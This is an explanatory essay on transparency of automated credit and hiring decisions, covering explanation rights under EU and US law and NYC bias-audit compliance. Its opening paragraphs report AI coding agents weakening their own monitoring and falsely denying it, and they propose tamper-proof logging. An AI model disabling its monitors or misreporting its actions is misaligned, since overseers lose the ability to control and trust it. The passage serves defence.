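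Both cases arose in internal coding work, and OpenAI did not consider them its most serious, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company suggested the behaviour might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The two incidents show that an agent can interfere with its own monitoring without being under attack or instructed to hide anything, but they are too few to show how common this is.

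A hash chain would not have helped, because an agent that switches off the recorder leaves no entries to protect. The recorder therefore has to run under an account that the agent cannot use or change. Ana's lender could route all the agent's messages and tool calls through a separate program that logs each one before passing it on. The agent would then be unable to act if that program stopped. If the recorder also sent a regular signal to someone outside the team that runs the agent, that person would notice a failure sooner.

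The false denial also gives the lender reason to check whatever its agent reports about its own actions against outside records, such as the credit bureau's.

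## Is transparency to a regulator a substitute for transparency to the affected person?

Ana's lender could keep complete, tamper-evident logs and show them only to a regulator. The regulator might employ people who understand the model, promise to protect the lender's secrets and order changes if it found a fault. Ana would benefit without having to read anything, but she would not learn why the lender refused her. Can the lender meet its duty to her by showing the logs to someone else?

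### What each recipient can do with a disclosure

An oversight body examines a system over many cases, on behalf of people it will mostly never meet, whereas an affected person has only her own case.

| | Oversight body | Affected person |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient needs to know | How the system treats all applicants, including its data, model, error rates and results for different groups | What the lender read about her, what counted against her and under which rule |
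| What the recipient can understand | Technical records, if it has expert staff | A plain account of her own case, which she can compare with what she knows about her life |
| What the recipient has power to do | Demand documents, order changes and impose penalties | Correct the facts, contest the decision and change her plans |
| What the deployer owes | Access wide enough to judge the whole system | Grounds specific enough to check and answer, while she can still act on them |

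Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to show why sending both recipients the same files would not be enough. On O'Neill's account, transparency only requires disclosing information, which can fail to communicate anything to its audience. A good explanation depends on what people are asking and why they want to know. A regulator might need a 500-page report on how the lender tested its model, but that report would not mention the credit card that was wrongly on Ana's file. A letter about the card would help Ana, but the regulator would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

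### The case for telling only the regulator

The main argument for disclosing only to regulators is that they can find faults without the harm that publication would cause. In 2010 Pasquale proposed a similar approach, which he called "qualified transparency". Two US regulators would monitor search engines and internet carriers closely enough to understand them, while respecting these businesses' legitimate need for confidentiality. He also wanted the public to understand how these businesses shape the reputations of people and other companies.

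De Laat starts from the opposite position, that everyone should be able to see everything, and tests it against four objections: privacy, gaming, competition and the limits of what people could understand. None of these is a problem for a website that ranks hotels by guests' reviews. The reviews are already public, and an owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. Visitors trust the ranking more if they know how it works, and the formula is usually a simple weighted sum. Credit models are harder to publish because their inputs only predict whether an applicant will repay, and an applicant may be able to change an input without becoming more likely to repay.

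Publishing the data behind a credit model would expose past borrowers, and data brokers could copy the files and resell them. De Laat would therefore let only oversight bodies see whole datasets, but he thinks individuals should be able to inspect their own entries. One of the entries under Ana's name belongs to somebody else, but privacy does not justify withholding the lender's reasons from her. The lender can leave out the other person's name and account number and tell her only that it counted a missed credit card payment under a different date of birth.

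A more difficult objection is that people could use what they learn about a model to game it. De Laat imagines tax evaders who stop making large gifts to charity because they learn that such gifts arouse suspicion, and borrowers who cancel their credit cards because a model counts cards against them. Developers could use only inputs that people cannot manipulate, or build models that anticipate evasion. When de Laat wrote in 2017, early experiments with spam filters suggested that models that anticipate evasion did only somewhat better against evaders. His immediate solution was to keep the model from the public but still give each person a report on the decision about her, because the report would offer her only limited clues for gaming the system later.

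In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argue that people often overstate the danger of a system being gamed once its rules are disclosed. A prisoner might take a course to improve his parole score, but this is gaming only if the course does him no good. They also suspect that a system that works only while secret is already fragile, since people with enough money may have worked out its rules. A system based entirely on traits nobody can change, such as race, would be hard to game but also hard to defend as fair.

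Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, disagrees with de Laat about who is most likely to misuse an explanation. He thinks the gaming objection is strongest against explanations to the people a system judges, since they would be the ones to change their behaviour. Whether he is right depends on what the explanations contain. If Ana's lender put exact scores in its letters, a few refused applicants could compare them and work out its formula, as Ana could with unlimited what-if tests. Someone in Ana's position could then borrow from a relative, pay off debts that the credit bureau can see until her debt ratio fell from 35 to 20, and gain the 30 points she needed. After receiving the loan, she could repay the relative and owe as much as before.

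The lender could make this harder by leaving exact scores out of its letters or asking where the money came from. It would have no such reason to hide the credit card from Ana, because she cannot use somebody else's missed payment to cheat. The objection is stronger in a fraud investigation, where telling a suspect which transactions raised suspicion might help her hide later ones. An investigator may then be right to delay an explanation or omit some details.

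De Laat also discusses Zarsky's worry that publishing a model can stigmatise people. If a profile treated membership of an ethnic group as a sign of risk, publishing it could make members of that group feel singled out and encourage others to distrust them. But the risk of stigma is a poor reason for not telling someone that her ethnicity counted against her, since that may be her best ground for complaint.

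Companies also object that disclosure would help their competitors. This affects the public sector too, because tax offices and border agencies buy much of their software from them. De Laat points out that some companies prosper while publishing their code, but he expects persuading the rest to take a long political struggle. He proposes that oversight boards inspect the models, starting with those that serve public purposes, and keep what they learn secret.

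A competitor would learn little from one applicant's reasons. *Slave to the Algorithm?* points out that a model rebuilt from explanations of individual decisions would usually work only for people similar to those who received the explanations. A simple formula like the one Ana's lender uses is easier to copy, but SCHUFA already lets consumers add up their own points, so a credit bureau can evidently operate without keeping such a formula secret.

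De Laat's fourth objection is that people might gain little from seeing a complex model because even experts struggle to interpret one. Unlike the other three, this objection does not favour regulators over the public. A regulator that cannot interpret a model can still test its accuracy, but it cannot explain why the model recommended refusing somebody. De Laat concludes that developers should put interpretability first, even if that makes models somewhat less accurate. Ana could still recognise a wrong entry in her file, however complicated the model was.

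De Laat has good reasons for not publishing datasets and models, but he does not support telling only the regulator. He thinks affected individuals should receive a full explanation of decisions about them, and suggests that oversight bodies should help make sure they get it.

### Fifty wrong files and a 15-point gap

Suppose a regulator audits 10,000 applications to Ana's lender, and the lender passes if no more than 1 per cent of the files contain another person's data. The regulator finds 50 such files, or 0.5 per cent, so the lender passes. The verdict may be sensible, because no lender has perfect files. But Ana's file is one of the 50, and the lender refused her because of a stranger's missed payment. If the lender then halved the number of wrong files, it would do better in its next audit, but Ana's might be among the 25 that remained.

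A regulator might also check only a sample, which can show it how often a system goes wrong without identifying most of the people wronged. If it drew 200 of the 10,000 files at random, it would find one mismatch on average and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. It would have a 2 per cent chance of drawing Ana's file.

A more thorough regulator could order the lender to search all 10,000 files for mismatched dates of birth and write to the applicants affected. That would help Ana because she would receive some of the reasons for the decision about her. The search would miss errors that only the applicant can recognise, such as a repaid debt still listed as owed.

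Now suppose the lender corrects every file and sends every refused applicant a faithful explanation. The 10,000 applicants belong to two groups of 5,000. The lender approves 3,000 people (60 per cent) in one group and 2,250 (45 per cent) in the other. Each of the 2,750 people it refuses in the second group gets a letter that is right about her income, missed payments and debts, but she could not discover the gap of 15 percentage points from it. Even if all 2,750 compared their letters, they would not know how many applicants the lender had approved in either group.

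The gap does not prove that the lender treats anyone unfairly, because people in the second group may have lower incomes, which the formula openly counts. But someone should check whether the lender could predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap, which would require running alternative models on all the files. Edwards and Veale point out that bias may be visible only across all of a system's users, and that researchers can find it hard to spot even with the whole dataset. An oversight body might still find it, but a person who has only their own decision letter has almost no chance of doing so.

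### The burden of using a right

Edwards and Veale's "transparency fallacy" suggests that Ana might not get much from her letter in any case. *Slave to the Algorithm?* compares explanations with online consent, which many people regard as the main protection for their personal data. Users usually accept a policy they have not read and cannot negotiate, so their consent mainly serves to legitimise whatever the company does with the data. Explanations could likewise legitimise a lender's decisions if it sent accurate letters that few applicants could use, and then cited the letters as evidence that it had treated everyone properly.

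The people who most need to contest a decision may have the least time, money and expertise to do so. In 2018 Edwards and Veale observed that even requesting one's own data took so much persistence that mainly journalists and insiders did it effectively. An explanation also comes after the harm, and it may not be what the person wants. In a case at the EU's Court of Justice, a Spanish man named Costeja González asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He apparently did not care why the search engine ranked the page so highly.

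Relying on regulators also has problems. Edwards and Veale described Europe's data protection authorities as badly underfunded, short of technical staff and faced with more breaches than any single agency could handle. Private certification might relieve some of the pressure, but certifiers depend on fees from the companies they must discipline. TrustE, which certified how US companies handled personal data, had long overlooked its members' major breaches or punished them lightly.

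These difficulties justify making explanations easier to use and no longer treating them as sufficient, but they do not justify abolishing them. A right that few people exercise can still protect others. If each of the 50 applicants with a wrong file independently had a 5 per cent chance of spotting and reporting the mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be about 92 per cent. The others would benefit if the lender then had to check their files for the same fault. Without explanations or access to their data, the chance of any of them noticing would be much smaller.

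### Dependence on officials and experts

The political theorist Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations give individuals a way to get what they want but also make them more dependent on the state. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they would have to change to get their child back, such as keeping appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see how the change would make their child safer.

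Human officials make such demands too, but a parent can argue with a caseworker. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice reinforce the patterns it relies on and so make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

Pamuk uses the US government's "Catch and Revoke" policy to show how an explanation that people can act on could do harm. In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those whose posts supported terrorist groups. She cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. If the government told a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa, other students could protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, but they would be censoring themselves without learning whether the policy was justified.

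More technical detail would not necessarily solve this problem, because most people would need experts to interpret it. According to Pamuk, these experts often work for the companies that built the systems, which gives them power over both officials and the public. She discusses a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores children's risk of maltreatment to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The county was unusually open about the tool, publishing much of its data, explaining its methods and commissioning outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities that staff had reduced by distrusting the scores, and another critic thought the tool discriminated against the poor. Pamuk objects that this dispute stayed among experts and that officials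 never defended their choices in a public forum that reached the families most affected.

Pamuk therefore wants governments to give the public a "system-level justification". Officials would have to explain what they wanted the system to achieve, how they turned that aim into something measurable, which mistakes they preferred to risk and who gained or lost as a result. Loi and colleagues' design publicity would supply much of this information. Pamuk also wants officials to defend their choices in public and face consequences if people reject their reasons.

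Her most convincing example is how the UK government calculated school-leaving grades when the Covid-19 pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The method used each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their students. It raised the same problem as a learned model, although it was not one. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. A counterfactual explanation might have shown one of these students that she would have got a better grade if her teachers had ranked her higher, but it would not have revealed that the system favoured private schools. The government's account of its aims, which included preventing grade inflation, helped the public trace the unfair results to decisions people had made. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's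 most senior civil servant resigned.

A justification of this kind could show whether Ana's lender had good reasons for its formula, but it would not reveal the mistake in her file. Pamuk's worry about dependence also applies less to facts than to advice. If the lender told Ana to earn another €6,000, she would have to trust that the lender was right. But if it told her that it had counted a missed credit card payment, she could check the claim herself and would depend on the lender less than before.

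### A duty that comes with power

Lazar's argument begins with the power that these systems give to the people who use them. He defines power as one-way control, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. An organisation governs when it settles, carries out and enforces the norms by which an institution works, and governments and large technology companies increasingly use opaque systems to do so. His argument for a duty of explanation has four main steps:

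1. Power over others threatens their freedom, their equality with the powerful and their ability to govern themselves together.
2. Good results are normally not enough to answer this threat. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act.
3. People cannot hold the powerful to these standards unless they can find out whether the powerful are meeting them.
4. The powerful must therefore be able to explain how they reached their decisions, and who made them, in a way that a reasonably competent citizen can understand.

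To support the third step, Lazar imagines a town that secretly chooses 100 residents at random as litter officers and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She may be telling the truth about her appointment, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

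On Lazar's view, the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only in part to the people they decide about. They need not explain every decision as long as they can do so when asked. Lazar also accepts that elected representatives can sometimes receive an explanation on the public's behalf. For example, an army that uses AI against an enemy should explain its methods in secure conditions to representatives of the civilians it protects, but not to the enemy.

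A regulator could examine Ana's lender on the community's behalf, but Lazar's standards for proper procedure include due process for the individual. Someone who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and reasons behind it and mount a defence. If a regulator applied these standards and learned that Ana had never had that chance, it would have to find fault with the procedure, even if it had access to the files itself.

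Lazar's argument is stronger against a benefits office than against a private lender. He distinguishes between authorities that act in the public's name, companies that do a public job on the public's behalf, and companies that exercise power only with the public's permission. Companies in the last group must be able to show that they have permission, but the procedural standards may not apply to them. Ana's lender probably belongs to this group, so Vredenburgh's argument from the interest in self-advocacy supports her claim against it better than Lazar's does.

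Pamuk objects that Lazar's tests are too legalistic. The minister had authorised the exam algorithm, it followed rules and it did not discriminate on any ground the law forbids. She argues that it was therefore legitimate by Lazar's criteria, yet the public found it unfair because it disadvantaged state schools. Lazar could reply that he also asks whether the powerful pursue justified aims. But his publicity requirement covers only procedure and authority, so Pamuk seems right that it would not have obliged the government to defend the aims behind the grades.

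### Could someone else receive Ana's reasons?

If individuals lack the time and expertise to use explanations, a consumer organisation or caseworker could receive the explanations for them. Edwards and Veale note that the GDPR lets people authorise an outside body to complain and go to court for them, and allows EU countries to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. When a body needs authorisation, an affected person first has to notice that something is wrong and ask for help. Edwards and Veale also worry that the prospect of compensation could attract people who go looking for claims.

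A representative with access to the whole record could spot the mismatched date of birth without speaking to Ana. But if the error were a debt that Ana had already repaid, the representative would have to ask her about it, because nothing in the lender's file would look wrong. A useful representative therefore has to be able to discuss the reasons for the decision with the person she represents.

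Suppose the lender suspected Ana of fraud and agreed to show its reasons only to a representative who promised not to reveal them. The representative could check whether the lender had followed its own rules and ask whether its evidence was strong enough. But the representative could not ask Ana whether she had opened a particular credit card account without revealing what the lender was looking at. This arrangement may be the best available when secrecy is essential. The representative would still miss some mistakes, though, and the lender should not treat the arrangement as equivalent to telling Ana.

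A representative also cannot give people everything they might want from an explanation. A caseworker could contest the refusal for Ana and advise her on which debts to pay first. But Ana would not understand what had happened to her merely because her caseworker did, and Rubel and colleagues think people can have a claim to that understanding even when they cannot act on it. Ana may prefer to leave the details to someone else, but a regulator does not make that choice for her by receiving the lender's files without asking her.

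A representative with many clients is better placed than any one of them to notice that several were refused because of debts under other people's dates of birth. She would be less likely to discover the gap between approval rates of 60 and 45 per cent, because people who got their loans would have little reason to contact her. Edwards and Veale describe a similar limitation in WhoTargetsMe, a project whose volunteers installed a tool to track the political advertisements they saw online during a British general election. The results were partial and unrepresentative because they covered only people who had chosen to take part. A consumer organisation could still take its clients' letters to the regulator, which could search all 10,000 files for the same fault.

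## What does the law now give each of them, and is it obeyed?

Ana's lender refused her on 3 March 2026. If she lives in the EU, only one of the three EU laws that might entitle her to an explanation applied on that date. The other two began to apply later that year. Regulators already have wide powers to demand records from a lender, but no law yet requires lenders to keep many of those records.

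| Who | Legal basis | What they can demand | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An account of how a fully automated decision used their data | 25 May 2018 |
| Affected person | AI Act, Article 86 | The role of a high-risk AI system in a decision, and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until 2 December 2027 |
| Affected person | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing, and a review of it | 20 November 2026 |
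| Oversight body | GDPR, Article 58 | All personal data, and any information it needs for its work | 25 May 2018 |
| Oversight body | AI Act, Article 74 | The provider's documentation and training data and, if necessary, its source code | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight body | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Systems that can keep logs, and providers and deployers that store them | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight body | AI Act, Article 21 | Proof that a system meets the rules, and the logs that its provider controls | 2 December 2027 |

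The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III identifies many of these by their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or decisions about public benefits.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An organisation can use them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In those cases, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

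Credit bureaus used to tell anyone who asked for this information that they only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case, the bureau gave this reply after a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

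In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit bureau is then responsible for the score. The ruling did not determine how much the bureau must disclose, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. That question came to the court in a dispute over a phone contract.

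### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

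The company had told CK very little. She knew her score, and that the company had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that this was not enough. But when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city replied that the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then took the city to court.

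The Vienna court noticed that the company's information seemed wrong. The score it had given CK suggested very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the data used for each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law entitled her to all of this.

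On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. The court suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had sent CK.

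The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the lender had refused Ana because of her neighbourhood, a letter giving missed payments as the reason would break the law. The ruling also means a lender cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) just by sending its decision log, at least if the log is long. But the lender still needs some such record to know which procedure it applied in March.

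The court suggests using a counterfactual, so a lender could apparently comply by telling Ana that an income of €38,000 would have been enough, which would not reveal the mistake to her. The court partly makes up for this by pointing to the opening words of Article 15(1), which separately give people a right to access their data so that they can check it. Ana should therefore ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation. Under *Pankki S*, she might also be able to get a copy of the access log if she needs it to understand how the lender used her data.

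### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy may justify leaving out some details, but should not lead to a refusal to provide anything.

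This gives the oversight body a more limited role than de Laat's objections to publication might suggest. It receives the secret material to decide what CK can have, not as a substitute for disclosure to her. This would work well for Ana, because her lender could not plausibly claim as a trade secret the fact that it had counted a credit card belonging to someone born in 1978.

However, CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. The expert's list of scores would have let her see whether the company had applied the same rule to other people, but those people's data are also protected. An authority or court might compare the scores without showing her the list, and she would then have to trust its conclusion.

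The remedy can also be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so CK's claim went back to Vienna.

### Refusals in which a person takes part

Article 15(1)(h) applies only when a decision is fully automated. If an employee at Ana's lender had read her file, considered the score of 310 and decided to refuse her, the lender could argue that it did not have to explain the logic to her. Whether that argument succeeded would depend partly on how heavily the employee relied on the score.

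The new Consumer Credit Directive largely takes this argument away from lenders. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, give her own view and request a review. If the lender refuses her after consulting a credit database, it must also tell her the result of the consultation, which database it used and which categories of data it considered. Ana could then find out which credit bureau the lender used.

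The directive did not apply when Ana's lender refused her in March. It does not cover mortgages. Each country implements it through its own legislation, so the details may differ.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. A person can use it if a deployer relied on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affected her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add little for a borrower. It could be the main EU right to an explanation for someone like Kyle Behm, if a recruiter had looked at his "red" score before rejecting him.

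The AI Act might not cover the simple formula at Ana's lender. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would matter whether the lender's staff chose the 40-point deduction or a training procedure calculated it, a distinction that the GDPR does not make.

### What the authorities will find in the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. But the Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for faces in a crowd. These logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

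For credit scoring, the Act specifies only the purposes of logging. A lender might record the time, the model version and the score, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system. Like Solozobov's minimal records, such a log would not contain enough information to rerun Ana's decision.

The international and European standards for AI logging could fill this gap, but both were unfinished when Smith described them in June. Following a standard is voluntary, but a system built to a European standard recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

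Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A lender that kept Ana's entry for exactly six months could delete it on 3 September, in the same month that she asks why it refused her. Banks must keep their logs with the other documents that financial law requires, possibly for longer. A minimum period based on how long Ana has to contest the decision would be more useful to her.

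Besides the logs, authorities will be able to obtain a provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system, under Article 74. They can also see the source code if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the responsible authority is normally the financial supervisor. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, according to the official text of this year's amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it can order companies to preserve data for an investigation.

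These powers may be hardest to use on systems built with another company's model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into a list of questions for anyone building a recruitment system. They focused on systems that use a rented language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The company that builds such a system must prove that it meets the requirements, but some of the evidence belongs to the model's supplier. Punzi and colleagues warn that any gap in the evidence is passed on to the employer, who may be unable to oversee the system properly, and eventually to the applicants.

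The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. That should help, although a small recruitment firm may have little bargaining power against a large AI company.

### A right to explanation before a duty to log

The AI Act's main duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a month earlier, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, and these delays had made the rules more burdensome than expected.

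The regulation postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the articles on logging, documentation and the duties of deployers. It did not amend Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in Chapter IX. Mahale concludes that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the records that could support an explanation are not required until 16 months after that date. A deployer could therefore have to explain a system's role in a decision without having been required to record what the system did.

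It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes the systems on that list high-risk, has been postponed. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. Until it applies, a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk, or that nobody can tell which listed systems are exempt.

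An applicant could answer that Annex III is already part of the Act and clearly lists credit scoring. She could add that the legislators chose carefully what to postpone. They made an exception for one paragraph of Article 6, on guidelines, so they could easily have postponed Article 86.

The amended Article 111 creates a bigger obstacle for the applicant. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The only exception in this provision is for the Act's outright prohibitions. "Operators" includes deployers, so the provision covers a lender that already uses a credit model. On a literal reading, the lender would owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until after that date, and then only if the model's design had changed significantly.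 The applicant might reply that Article 111 concerns the technical requirements for older systems and not people's rights, but its wording has no such limit. The literal reading therefore seems stronger, though only a court can settle the matter.

Article 111's exemption for older systems also affects the duty to log. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the exemption a grace period, but for a private lender it has no fixed end. A lender that started using a model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to keep logs of it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

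The gap matters less to borrowers than to other people. A refused borrower can use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive instead of Article 86. The GDPR also requires a lender to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, which it would find difficult if it kept no record of the decision. But a jobseeker rejected by a recruiter who used a ranking tool may have no other EU right to an explanation, so she has the most to lose if Article 86 is unusable.

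### Credit notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, an American lender would have had to tell Ana its decision without being asked, normally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refused her, it would also have had to give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she could request them. Under the regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score is expressly insufficient as a reason, so the letter Ana received, "Your credit score was too low", would be unlawful as a statement of reasons. A proper one might mention late payments on debts to other lenders.

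A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the refusal was based on a credit report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report and can dispute any errors in it. From the two notices, Ana would learn that missed payments had counted against her and where to look for the mistake. The lender must generally keep the application and related records for 25 months after notifying her, which is over four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

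In these notices, the lender does not have to justify its rule or say how much each reason counted. Official guidance lets it choose the reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and switching from one comparison to the other can move Ana's income above her missed payments in the list. Even so, for someone whose credit file contains an error, a short list of reasons and the name of the bureau may be more useful than a longer account of the model.

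### California, Colorado and Australia

California's privacy regulator will enforce new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses technology without human involvement to make a significant decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. Afterwards, people can ask what the technology was used for, how it processed their information and how the business used its output. The answer resembles the explanation CK won in the EU, but the business can leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to an authority.

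Many lenders may not be covered by these rules, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers. A refused borrower in California would still rely mainly on the federal notices. The new rules offer more to employees and tenants, unless the business avoids the rules by having someone properly review each decision.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. If a high-risk system had helped to refuse someone, the law would have entitled that person to the principal reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. All three rights would have suited Ana's case well. But the state later postponed the law, and as of December 2026 it is still working on rules for automated decisions, so people there cannot yet be sure what rights they will have.

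Australia's new duty begins on 10 December 2026 and is much less demanding. Organisations covered by its Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially helps to make, and which kinds of personal information the program uses. Ana could learn from such a policy that her lender scores applicants automatically using their credit history. But the policy would be the same for every customer, so it would not tell her why the lender refused her.

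### What New York employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 has required transparency in automated hiring since July 2023, long enough for researchers to check whether employers follow it. It covers certain tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

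The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the same gap as in the invented audit of Ana's lender. The second group's ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. But Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might still face a discrimination claim under another law.

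Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications.

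These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Much of that software may not count as a decision tool under the city's rules. The rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person's judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, and outsiders cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score. A missing audit could therefore mean either that the law does not apply or that the employer has ignored it, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity.

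The published audits are also less reassuring than they look. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the ratios in the earlier study's collection exceeded 0.8, but an employer whose tool did badly would have had a reason to decide that the law did not apply. Many audits also lack data on some applicants' race or sex. Suppose an audit has data on race for 800 applicants, and the tool selected 240 of 400 in one group and 200 of 400 in the other. The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the second group also included 100 applicants who had not stated their race, and the tool selected only 20 of them, the group's true selection rate would be 220 of 500, or 44 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change the ratio this much.

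The reports were hard to find, and some did not stay available. The researchers knew of no public register, and some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could verify its figures. A rejected candidate might therefore be unable to see the audit report that applied when she sought the job.

### What the city failed to notice

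The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

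The department had relied mainly on complaints, but these often failed to reach it. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent went to the wrong place. The department had also not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training, better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

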